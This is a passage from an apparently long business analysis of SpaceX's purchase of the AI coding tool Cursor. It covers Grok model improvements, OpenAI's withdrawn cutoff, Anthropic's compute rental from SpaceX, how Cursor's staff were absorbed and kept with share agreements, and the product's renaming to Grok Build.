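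Grok 4.6 is a better comparison because SpaceXAI developed it from Grok 4.5 and kept the same base. Its five-point gain must have come from the later training stages, where Cursor's records and experience with coding agents were most relevant. But SpaceXAI also trained it for longer with an improved method, so Cursor's contribution explains only part of the gain.

Other companies were improving just as quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models from several developers had greatly changed the trade-off between price and ability within eight days in July. Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna both cost less per task than Grok 4.5. Axios described both SpaceX and Meta, which did not have Cursor, as making comebacks in the same week of August.

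It is similarly unclear how much Cursor gained from SpaceX's computers. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored only slightly below Grok 4.6 and cost the same per task. If Moonshot's terms had allowed it, an independent Cursor could perhaps have built its next Composer on Kimi K3 and had a comparable model that summer, though depending on Moonshot would have been risky.

The best sign of Cursor's influence is that Grok 4.5 did particularly well on coding and other long tasks that involve tools, and used far fewer tokens than its rivals. Records of real coding work should help with those abilities, and few programmers had been choosing Grok before. SpaceXAI could measure the effect directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with Cursor's records and one without. Until it publishes such a test, the most reasonable estimate is that size and computing power produced most of the improvement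 in Grok 4.5, and that Cursor made a real but smaller contribution to how well the model works as a coding agent.

Even that contribution came mainly from the April agreement. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before it owned Cursor, and Grok 4.7 came out only 38 days after the acquisition closed, so much of the work on it was probably done earlier. SpaceX would have kept the early improvements without buying Cursor, so the benefits of the purchase itself would have to come from later models and from customers who keep using them.

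## Competitors' models inside Cursor

When SpaceX bought Cursor, it took over a business that depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies SpaceX was trying to catch up with through Grok. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor. It reversed that decision on 2 December, and Cursor's successor, Grok Build, now offers models from all three companies.

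### Why developers wanted a choice of models

Claude Code and Codex are built around their owners' models. Cursor let developers switch between several companies' models in one editor. This was useful because the best coding model changed often, and different models were best at different kinds of work. A developer could use a cheap model for routine edits and an expensive one for a difficult bug. Employers only had to approve and pay for one tool.

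In July 2026 Cursor automated part of the choice of model with Cursor Router, which picks one for each request. According to the jobs site Simplify, it saved three large customers 30% to 50% compared with using Claude Opus 4.8. Three customers are too few to show what a typical customer would save.

Granda considered this neutrality Cursor's strongest protection against competitors. But it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI, competitors that could raise their prices, hold back their newest models or stop supplying Cursor.

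When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to Claude, according to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC. Cursor's customers therefore had reason to worry about what would happen once a model developer owned Cursor too.

### How suppliers' prices affect Cursor's margin

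Suppose a company pays $40 a month for a developer's Cursor subscription, and the developer uses 4 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens that month. At Claude Opus 4.8's July prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Cursor pays $20 for input and $10 for output, leaving $10 of the subscription.

The table shows how that changes with the supplier's price and with a switch to Grok 4.5, which cost $2 and $6. The last row assumes that SpaceX can run Grok for half its list price.

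| Model | Cost of tokens | Left from $40 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 at list price | $30.00 | $10.00 | 25% |
| Opus 4.8 after a 20% price rise | $36.00 | $4.00 | 10% |
| Opus 4.8 after a 20% price cut | $24.00 | $16.00 | 40% |
| Grok 4.5 bought at list price | $10.40 | $29.60 | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 run by Cursor's owner | $5.20 | $34.80 | 87% |

A 20% rise in the supplier's price would cut what Cursor keeps by 60%. Even without raising its price, the supplier can undercut Cursor with its own subscription. If running Opus costs Anthropic half the list price, Anthropic spends $15 on work that costs Cursor $30. Anthropic could then sell a competing subscription for $30 and keep $15, while Cursor would keep nothing at that price.

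Actual figures may differ from this example because large buyers often negotiate discounts, and Cursor can limit heavy users or charge them extra. Cursor's owner also has to pay to train its own model. In this example, moving a developer from Opus to that model saves $24.80 a month, or about $300 a year. A company that spent $300 million a year on training would need to move about a million developers to recover it.

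That was a serious obstacle for an independent Cursor, which had just over a million daily users in April. SpaceX was going to train Grok anyway, so each Cursor user who switched to it would improve SpaceX's profits without adding much to its training costs.

### What changed when SpaceX became the owner

SpaceX now had a strong reason to steer Cursor's users towards Grok. In the example, it keeps $34.80 a month from a developer who uses Grok and only $10 from one who uses Claude. If it removed Claude and left only Grok, it would make more money that month even if seven in ten developers cancelled. But it would lose their future subscriptions and the coding records it wanted for training, so removing Claude would be a poor way to protect a $60 billion purchase. SpaceX could encourage the switch more gently by making Grok the default, giving it more generous usage limits or having Router choose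 it more often.

Suppliers now also had reason to worry that SpaceX, which controlled both Cursor and Grok, might use their models' answers to train Grok. This method, called distillation, transfers some of one model's ability to another without access to the first model's internal parameters. IDC argued that Cursor was an especially rich source of such answers because it produced many of them across writing, debugging and reviewing code.

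SpaceXAI trained Grok on records from Cursor. When a developer accepts an edit in Cursor, the record may include code that Claude or GPT wrote. SpaceXAI described the data only briefly and did not say whether it had removed competitors' answers. There is no evidence that it trained on them improperly, and IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

Suppliers still had reasons to stay. Cursor paid them for every request and offered their models to developers who might never install Claude Code or Codex. If one supplier left, the others could win much of its business inside Cursor.

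Under the merger agreement, SpaceX bore the risk that a supplier would leave. In its statement at closing, Cursor did not promise that competitors' models would stay.

### OpenAI's cutoff and its reversal

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and would not supply any new models before then. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had done so through distillation, using OpenAI's outputs to train Grok.

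A change-of-control clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI said it was giving as much notice as the contract allowed. The proposed cutoff was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract's deadline probably ran from that day. Cursor could have chosen an earlier date, according to *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026).

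The admission about xAI gave OpenAI a good reason for concern, but OpenAI also stood to gain commercially, and either motive could explain its August decision. IDC expected the cutoff to strengthen Codex by removing a leading competitor's direct access to OpenAI's models, and thought this helped explain why OpenAI would give up the revenue from Cursor.

Musk responded that he "couldn't care less". Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX later acted more in line with Truell's reply than with Musk's.

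Even after a cutoff, developers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API key, a code that lets a program send requests to OpenAI on the developer's account. They would have paid OpenAI's standard prices. IDC thought this could also help OpenAI find and stop misuse, because each developer would have a direct contract with OpenAI.

A personal key would not have replaced everything. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's most convenient features needed models supplied through Cursor. Large customers would also have had to manage keys and a second bill. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, EU rules on switching providers offered little help because they protect only customers who want to leave a provider.

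OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access past the 12 November deadline. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement under which Grok Build would offer the GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report. The agreement added stronger protections governing how SpaceX and its customers could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

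Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies, but the announcement did not explain what had changed. The change may be a system that keeps OpenAI's answers out of Grok's training data. OpenAI agreed to continue once it had the new protections, which suggests that its concern about misuse was real. Better financial terms could also have helped change its mind.

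The dispute affected customers even though OpenAI never carried out the full cutoff. OpenAI had refused to supply new models to Cursor, so customers who relied on Cursor's own supply apparently waited more than two months for Astra, which was already available elsewhere by 21 September.

By early December the position was as follows.

| Supplier | Its own coding tool | Restriction since the purchase closed | Models in Grok Build |
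|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | None announced | Claude |
| OpenAI | Codex | Planned cutoff and no new models, reversed on 2 December | GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2 |
| Google | Antigravity | None announced | Gemini |

The companies have not published their supply contracts, so it is unclear how long each one lasts, what SpaceX pays, or whether Anthropic's and Google's contracts include change-of-control clauses like OpenAI's.

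### Anthropic's contract to rent SpaceX's computers

Within hours of OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown responded that the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was also renting a large part of SpaceX's data centres.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months while SpaceX made the capacity available. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Under the terms in the version of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, either side could end the deal at any time with 90 days' notice. By June SpaceX had added an initial three months in which neither side could give notice.

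The $45 billion was a possible total, but much less was guaranteed. On 28 May, Musk described the contract as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement let it earn money from its computers and still take them back for its own projects. Anthropic kept ownership of its models and data.

The day after Musk's post, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract publicly. SpaceX based its case for not filing on the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX and Anthropic later changed the terms, and the new terms became public in October, when Anthropic filed for its own stock market listing.

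| | Terms in June | Terms in October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Possible total | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX a total of $120.5 billion until 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's filing. Anthropic could avoid much of that total by leaving in 2027.

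SpaceX's filings identify its largest customer only as "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's source confirmed that this was Anthropic and that it supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, more than the US government. The same customer's share was 19.5% in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

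A 34.5% share of $14.6 billion is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue for the quarter. The original contract would have brought in only $3.75 billion, so Anthropic was probably paying for extra capacity before December.

Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. It signed a contract in June, with full payments starting in October, and could cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed a September delivery date, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

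### Does the rental contract make a Claude cutoff less likely?

Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX probably affected its decision to promise Cursor more capacity, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic made that promise after a competitor had bought Cursor, whereas it had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when a competitor moved to buy Windsurf. IDC inferred from this that the relationship with SpaceX mattered, and called access to SpaceX's computers a plausible reason. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has said that their computer rental contract requires Anthropic to supply Claude to Cursor.

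The sums involved support IDC's view. Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity, slightly more than Cursor's annualized revenue in May. Whatever Cursor pays for Claude is therefore small by comparison. Anthropic would be unwise to risk that capacity just to take some customers from Cursor.

But SpaceX could not easily threaten to take the computers away from Anthropic. If it ended the contract, it would lose about a third of its revenue until it found another tenant. Under the October terms, it also can't give notice before January, so any threat would take months to carry out. If Anthropic cut Cursor off from Claude, SpaceX could respond in smaller ways, such as refusing to rent Anthropic more capacity.

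The dependence also discourages SpaceX from removing Claude. Anthropic has contracts with other computing suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda, and can leave SpaceX in 2027. SpaceX would take a large risk if it angered its biggest customer to move some Cursor users to Grok.

Anthropic's decision has simpler explanations, however. When OpenAI announced its departure, Anthropic had a chance to win OpenAI's users inside Cursor, and Brown's promise of more capacity within hours fits that motive well. Windsurf is also an imperfect comparison because its prospective owner, OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's strongest competitors in coding, while SpaceX was still trying to catch up.

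OpenAI's return shows that a supplier doesn't need a rental contract to stay. It does not appear to rent computers from SpaceX, and it had a bitter dispute with Musk, but it still agreed to terms. The rental contract gives Anthropic and SpaceX an extra reason to cooperate for now, but that reason could weaken from January, when they can start to give notice. A much better Grok would also give them less reason to cooperate, because SpaceX would need Claude less and Anthropic would have more reason to fear SpaceX as a competitor.

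### Will Grok Build stay neutral?

SpaceX's promises became clearer over the autumn. When it renamed Cursor on 30 November, it said the core app, including its support for other companies' models, had not changed, and that its terminal tool would also offer models from Anthropic, Google and open-source developers. Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). Two days later, the company said it was committed to offering a variety of third-party models.

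Ehsan still thought the new name could suggest lock-in to developers who had chosen Cursor for its neutrality. The concern is reasonable because a product named after one model looks less neutral, though the name doesn't restrict which models developers can choose.

SpaceX's conduct is better evidence of its intentions than its promises are. The only announced restriction came from a supplier, and SpaceX then negotiated to bring OpenAI's models back, accepting stronger limits on how it could use their outputs. If SpaceX had mainly wanted to move everyone to Grok, it could have let OpenAI leave and blamed OpenAI for the loss. It evidently thought customers would miss OpenAI's models.

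Even if Cursor keeps offering every model, it may not treat them equally. IDC reported in early September that Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful use in Cursor within weeks of its release, but usage alone doesn't show whether developers chose it because it was good and cheap or because Cursor promoted it.

Router makes the problem harder for customers to judge. Sending a request to Grok instead of Claude may save the customer money and also earn SpaceX more. SpaceX could address this by publishing how often Router chooses each model, along with the cost and success rate of the work. It could also let customers exclude particular models and compare the results.

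Business customers can reduce their dependence without leaving. Popular AI advised developers to avoid workflows that work with only one model supplier on one platform. For example, a company can keep its project instructions and tests in its own code repository and regularly try the same tasks in Claude Code or Codex. This takes some work, but it would make a future cutoff much less disruptive and let the company check whether Grok Build's default model is the best one for its code.

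## Moving Cursor's staff into SpaceX

SpaceX began hiring from Cursor before it had the right to buy the company. In March 2026 its AI division, then called xAI, hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two of Cursor's engineering leaders. Five months later, Cursor's managers told the rest of the staff that they would also join the division's teams.

### The March hires

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and more than half of them had left by March 2026. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?*, an article on a site for Tesla owners, suggested that Musk wanted a smaller group of leaders who reported directly to him, including the two people from Cursor, rather than a replacement for the broad founding team. The article is weak evidence of Musk's intentions, but the hires do show that the division was looking for people who knew how to build coding tools.

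Hiring Milich and Ginsberg cost far less than buying Anysphere. They could bring their experience to xAI, but Anysphere kept its customers, its records of developers' work and the code the two had worked on. The compute agreement in April gave SpaceX help from more of Cursor's engineers, and the purchase then brought in everyone on the staff who chose to stay.

### What Cursor told its staff in August

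Cursor held a staff meeting on Thursday 6 August, eight days before the purchase closed. Managers reportedly said that Cursor would not run as a separate unit and that SpaceX would spread Cursor's employees across SpaceXAI's teams. Within days of closing, the employees would move to SpaceX's Slack workspace, internal systems and reporting lines. *Cursor，即将彻底消失* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the meeting in detail, based on the original report by The Information, which relied on unnamed sources.

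Managers also announced at the meeting that new products would not carry the Cursor name, and some employees asked why. Truell had told employees earlier in the year that SpaceXAI saw the brand and Cursor's relationships with business customers as important assets, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

The official statements were much vaguer. In its announcement on 14 August, Cursor described a larger horizon "while keeping the work familiar" and did not mention teams or managers. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that the announcement included no change of leadership. It added that Cursor had kept its name and blog, and had announced the purchase of another startup, Firetiger, the day before.

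Anysphere's purchase of Firetiger and its separate blog are weak signs of independence. Anysphere needed SpaceX's consent to spend more than $5 million on an acquisition, so SpaceX probably approved the purchase unless it cost $5 million or less. A company can also keep its own blog long after its engineers start reporting to new managers.

The anonymous account of the meeting is probably the better guide. Managers reportedly said that the purchase could close as early as the following Friday, which it did, and SpaceX later dropped the Cursor name. This makes the rest of the account more believable, but doesn't prove that SpaceX carried out the reorganisation exactly as planned. In September Cursor still said it had trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, as if they were two teams.

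### The company that survives on paper

Anysphere still exists as a legal company, but its organisation can be broken up as planned. An engineer can be employed by Anysphere and report to a manager at SpaceXAI. Customers can have contracts with Anysphere for a product that people throughout SpaceXAI work on.

The merger agreement gave SpaceX full control over who ran the subsidiary. Anysphere's directors and officers had to resign at closing, and X67's officers, led by Johnsen, took over as its officers. Unless SpaceX reappointed him, Truell legally stopped being Anysphere's chief executive on 14 August, although he kept working for the group.

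Two weeks later, Truell spoke as a SpaceX executive about the dispute with OpenAI, and he spoke for the product again when SpaceX renamed it on 30 November. He evidently remained one of the leaders of the coding business. Cursor's announcement that the deal had closed gave no new titles for him or the two other founders who had stayed at the company, Sualeh Asif and Aman Sanger.

### How SpaceX used pay to keep people

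California, where Cursor is headquartered, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, so SpaceX had to make leaving expensive for Cursor's employees.

SpaceX had also accepted the risk that Cursor's employees would leave before closing. Under the merger agreement, harm to employee relations caused by the deal itself did not count as serious damage to the business. If dozens of engineers had resigned in July because they did not want to work for Musk, SpaceX could not have backed out on those grounds.

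The first incentive to stay was the share awards that employees had not yet earned. SpaceX converted these into its own awards on the same vesting schedule, so an employee who had two years left to vest before the merger still had two years left after it. The unvested stock units alone were worth about $3.8 billion at closing. Anysphere had just over 300 employees at the end of 2025, and even if that number had tripled by August, the average would be about $4 million per employee. Individual holdings probably varied widely, since a startup's early employees usually hold much more.

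The agreement also gave holders "termination protections", which Anysphere described in a schedule that SpaceX left out of its public filing. Such protections usually let employees keep some or all of their awards if the buyer dismisses them without good cause. They make layoffs more expensive for the buyer but don't help people who resign.

Unvested awards do little to retain founders and early employees who have already earned most of their shares. SpaceX used "revest" agreements for some of these people, under which they must keep working to earn some of their shares again and forfeit any they have not re-earned if they leave too soon. Benzinga described this as a common way to keep key employees after an acquisition, and took it as a sign that SpaceX may have wanted the engineers as much as the software.

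Some shareholders who worked at Anysphere signed revest agreements before the merger agreement of 16 June. Anysphere had to make reasonable efforts to get the other people on an agreed list to sign before closing. SpaceX did not publish the list or the terms, so it is unclear how many people signed, how many shares they put at risk or for how long.

Founders may agree to earn their own shares a second time because a buyer may refuse to pay $60 billion for a company if its founders can leave right after the sale. Even with the risk of forfeiting them, the founders' shares can be worth more with the deal than without it.

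The following example is invented. An engineer has 1,000 Anysphere shares, already earned, and 300 stock units that vest in three equal yearly parts. Each Anysphere share becomes 10 SpaceX shares, and SpaceX's share price stays at $130. The engineer then has 10,000 SpaceX shares and 3,000 stock units, worth $1.69 million in total. Under a revest agreement, the engineer must earn half of the 10,000 shares again, in two equal yearly parts. The table shows what happens if the engineer resigns after exactly one year.

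| Holding | Keeps | Loses | Value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outside the revest agreement | 5,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Shares under the revest agreement | 2,500 | 2,500 | $325,000 |
| Converted stock units | 1,000 | 2,000 | $260,000 |
| Total | 8,500 | 4,500 | $585,000 |

Without the revest agreement, the engineer would lose $260,000 by resigning, so the agreement more than doubles the loss. The effect depends on SpaceX's share price. At $65 a share, the engineer would lose about $290,000 by resigning, which a competitor could make up much more easily.

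In its accounts, SpaceX will probably treat shares under revest agreements like unvested awards, as staff costs over the next few years.

Money may do less to keep the founders. The Next Web reported that the purchase made all four of them billionaires, including Arvid Lunnemark, who had left in 2025. A founder who would still have hundreds of millions of dollars after breaking a revest agreement has a much weaker financial reason to stay than an engineer with most of their wealth in unvested stock units, and can afford to leave over a disagreement about the product.

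For one year after closing, SpaceX must keep each remaining Cursor employee's combined base pay and target cash bonus at least as high as before. Other benefits must be broadly comparable, and severance terms must be no worse. These commitments do not cover new share awards or require SpaceX to keep anyone employed.

The merger agreement also gives employees no right to enforce this promise. Only the companies that signed it can, and SpaceX has owned Cursor, the other party, since 14 August. Employees have firmer protection from their own employment and severance contracts, which SpaceX agreed to honour.

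### Musk's first address to Cursor's staff

Musk joined a video meeting of Cursor's staff on the day the purchase closed. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Gizmodo noted that the report relied on five anonymous insiders and that this was apparently the first time Musk had addressed the whole staff. According to Gizmodo's summary, Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant in their markets, unlike the AI business, and presented Cursor's staff as his way of catching up.

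The account is plausible because Musk had already said much the same publicly about SpaceXAI's position in coding. The Next Web also reported that he told SpaceX's own staff that month that the company "must succeed on the software front".

If the account is right, Musk had given Cursor's staff the new job of making Grok competitive. As an independent company, Cursor needed to sell the best coding tool it could, whichever company's model it used. The two goals often overlap, since a better Grok also improves the tool. But engineers who are preparing training exercises for Grok have less time to improve the editor or make Claude work better in it.

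### Absorbing Cursor or leaving it separate

The best argument for absorbing Cursor is that SpaceX owned two competing coding agents. SpaceXAI had released its own in May, and two separate teams would have kept building similar features and pursuing the same customers. Within four months of closing, SpaceX had put its coding tools under one name and moved its terminal tool onto Cursor's agent harness. That would have been much harder if each team had kept its own managers and plans.

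Absorbing a company also makes sense when the buyer mainly wants its staff's skills. SpaceXAI had lost many of its own senior people, and if Cursor had stayed separate, it could have helped only with projects its own managers agreed to.

But the two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 together before the purchase closed. Cursor also developed Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's personal AI agent, which came out on 11 August. SpaceX therefore didn't need to break up Cursor to get its engineers' help with new models. Grok 4.7 came out too soon after closing to show whether the new organisation worked better than the old partnership.

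Separation would also have helped protect customers' data. In the weeks before Grok Bot's release, engineers at Cursor found a potential problem, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation shows that Cursor's staff saw a boundary between the two companies that they had to protect, though it doesn't show that any data was misused. Once everyone shares the same systems and managers, that boundary depends on SpaceX's internal rules about who can see which data.

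Moving the staff matters to model suppliers as well as customers. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor because of its new owner, and keeping the staff separate would not have changed the ownership. But if Cursor had run its own systems, it might have convinced OpenAI more easily that answers from OpenAI's models would not end up in Grok's training data. OpenAI returned only after SpaceX accepted stronger protections.

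Microsoft was slower to integrate GitHub, the code-hosting service it bought in 2018. It let GitHub keep its own chief executive for almost seven years, partly to reassure developers who distrusted Microsoft, and moved the service into its AI group only in 2025. SpaceX was in more of a hurry because it was already behind, and keeping Cursor independent for long would have delayed the help SpaceX was paying for.

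Merging Cursor into SpaceXAI is also hard to reverse. After spreading Cursor's engineers across other teams, SpaceX can't easily reassemble the company, which makes it harder to sell if the purchase disappoints. SpaceX could have kept Cursor separate for a year and still merged it afterward.

On balance, SpaceX had good reason to combine the engineers who built its two coding agents, and probably those who trained its models. It had much less reason to combine the people and systems that handled customers' code. Keeping those separate would have given businesses, which supplied most of Cursor's revenue, a clearer assurance about their data without slowing work on Grok much.

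## Replacing the Cursor name with Grok Build

The Cursor name outlasted the company's independence by three and a half months, until SpaceX renamed the product on 30 November 2026.

Truell had given an assurance earlier in the year that SpaceXAI saw the brand as an important asset. This wasn't a promise to keep it, but employees could easily have taken it as one, which may be why some of them questioned the switch to Grok's name at the staff meeting on 6 August. 凤凰网 presented the change as a reversal, in which the brand went within months from a "key asset" to something to phase out. That is a fair description of what happened to the brand, but Truell had also mentioned Cursor's relationships with business customers, which SpaceX could keep under another name as long as the customers didn't mind.

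### The August plan and "Sand"

The plan managers described at the meeting covered only new products, and Cursor had no immediate plans to rename existing tools, including the coding assistant, according to The Information's *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*. PYMNTS, summarising the same report, added that the decisions could still change and that SpaceX might choose a completely new name. As of early August, SpaceX had apparently not settled on calling the editor Grok Build.

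The first product to lose the Cursor name was a general-purpose agent that Cursor's staff called "Sand". Unlike Cursor's coding agent, which works on a codebase, Sand was meant for general office work. It gave each user one or more agents that ran their own computers in the cloud and signed in to the user's apps and websites. Managers said at the meeting that it could become Grok Bot, and SpaceXAI released it under that name five days later, on 11 August. The release came so soon that the choice was probably close to final when managers described it.

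The Grok Bot launch was only a partial rebranding. The download links and pricing buttons on SpaceXAI's page were Cursor's, as were the names of both paid plans, so customers who wanted the new Grok product had to buy a Cursor subscription. This was awkward, but the two companies were still separate for another three days, and Cursor could already charge customers.

When the purchase closed, Cursor wrote on X that its team would join SpaceXAI and help improve Grok Build and Grok Bot, according to traeai's *Cursor is now part of @SpaceX*. At the time, Grok Build was still SpaceXAI's own terminal tool and competed with Cursor.

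### What changed on 30 November

SpaceXAI, using its newer name, SpaceXSI, posted on X, "Today, Cursor becomes Grok Build." The Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app, and the older Grok Build became its companion for the terminal.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app | Cursor | Grok Build |
| Terminal tool | Grok Build, with its own agent harness | Grok Build, with Cursor's agent harness |
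| Calling the agent from Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira | @Cursor | @Build, from 7 December |
| Logo | Cursor's | Unchanged |
| Code editor and existing agent sessions | – | Unchanged |
| Models from other companies | Available in the desktop app | Available in both products |
| Command-line and API scripts | – | Still work |
| Prices and plans | – | No changes announced |

The terminal tool kept its name but changed more than the editor did. In the version described in xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, a developer could ask the agent for a plan, then approve it, comment on single steps or rewrite it before the agent changed any code. SpaceX kept the tool's interface but replaced its harness with Cursor's. Willison (2026) examined the old harness's source code in July and found tools for searching and editing files that SpaceXAI had adapted from two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the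 open-source OpenCode. Because both products now use the same harness, engineers can fix a problem in both at once.

SpaceX also made it easier to switch from competitors. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), the terminal tool can import a developer's Claude Code settings and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code or Codex. Developers can therefore switch mid-task without explaining the task again.

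The new @Build mention will cause most of the immediate work for customers. Many teams assign jobs to the agent in the services where they discuss their work, for example by writing "@Cursor, please fix this" under a bug report in Jira. From Monday 7 December they will have to type @Build instead. People will learn this quickly, but large companies may also have to find and replace the old mention in templates, automatic rules and staff guides.

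### The rewritten app

SpaceXAI released new software along with the new name and said, rather loosely, in a post on X that it had rewritten the product "from scratch". According to 凤凰网, the core of the update was a full rewrite of the Agents Window, the part of the app where developers start, watch and switch between coding agents, while the code editor stayed. Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, called the release a full rebuild, which seems to go too far.

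The old Agents Window depended on the internals of Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Cursor is built. Microsoft designed that editor mainly for one person working on a few open files. Someone supervising forty agents has to follow forty conversations, each of which keeps producing messages, test results and proposed edits. SpaceXAI separated the new window from Microsoft's code and says it can handle dozens or hundreds of agents at once. The company also says that switching between long conversations, which used to take several seconds, is now almost instant.

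All the performance figures come from SpaceXAI, which claimed that the app was three to ten times faster and used less memory, and that the Agents Window was three times more responsive. News outlets repeated these numbers without saying which computer the company used, how many agents were running or which operations it timed. The wide range suggests that some operations improved much more than others. The app may well be faster, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test by early December, so the size of the gain is unconfirmed.

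The claims about responsiveness and switching also concern the interface, and a faster interface doesn't make the agents work faster. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to fix a bug, and the developer opens its conversation four times and waits three seconds each time. Making the switch ten times faster saves about 11 seconds, less than 2% of the total. For a developer who switches between agents 300 times a day, the same improvement saves more than 13 minutes. The rewrite therefore matters most to people who run many agents at once, who are probably still a minority of Cursor's users.

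SpaceXAI also said that a small team of engineers, product managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to finish the rewrite in a few weeks, instead of the several months they had expected. This is believable because rewrites suit coding agents unusually well. The old window shows what the new one has to do, and engineers can test the new one against it.

But the comparison is with the team's own forecast, and software forecasts are often wrong. If a team expects a job to take four months and finishes in one, it seems to have worked four times as fast. If the job would have taken only two months without agents, the agents only doubled its speed. SpaceXAI didn't report how many people took part, what the computing cost or how many errors they had to correct. The new window, which the team finished in weeks, is also still in open beta, a public test version, and the company plans to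 offer it more widely over the coming weeks.

Smith (2026) argued in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that checking agents' work is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development. If a hundred agents each finish one change, and a developer needs ten minutes to review each change, the reviews take almost 17 hours. A window that can display hundreds of agents is of limited use until developers can check most of the results automatically.

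### The case for a single name

If SpaceX had kept two names for its coding agents, it would have needed two sets of instructions and two marketing campaigns, and customers would have kept asking which product to buy.

The new name also fits with a larger range of Grok products. 凤凰网 lists the Grok chatbot, Grok Build for programming, Grok Bot for office work, the Grok API for developers using the models in their own software, and Grok Origin, a code repository designed for AI agents. A company that already pays for one may be more willing to try another if they clearly belong together.

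By renaming Cursor, SpaceX also put the Grok name in front of programmers at thousands of companies that had never chosen a Grok product. 凤凰网 put Grok's adoption among businesses at only 7% in March, without explaining how it was measured, while Cursor counted most of the Fortune 500 as users.

Not all competitors name their coding tools after their models. Anthropic does with Claude Code, but OpenAI calls its coding agent Codex, Google calls its tool Antigravity, and Microsoft kept GitHub's name on Copilot. Musk is less attached to the names he acquires, and renamed Twitter to X nine months after buying it.

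### The case for keeping Cursor

Cursor was one of the best-known names in AI programming, and SpaceX will have to spend time and money to make Grok Build equally familiar. Constantin reports that OpenAI called the product "Grok Build (formerly Cursor)" two days after the change, when it announced that its models would stay. Companies often add such a reminder after a name change until readers no longer need it.

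"Build" is also an awkward name for a programming tool because programmers already use the word for turning source code into a working program. A developer who searches for help with a Grok Build error may have to sort through unrelated results. This problem is easy to exaggerate, though, since "cursor" was also an ordinary computing word, and Anysphere still made its product famous under that name.

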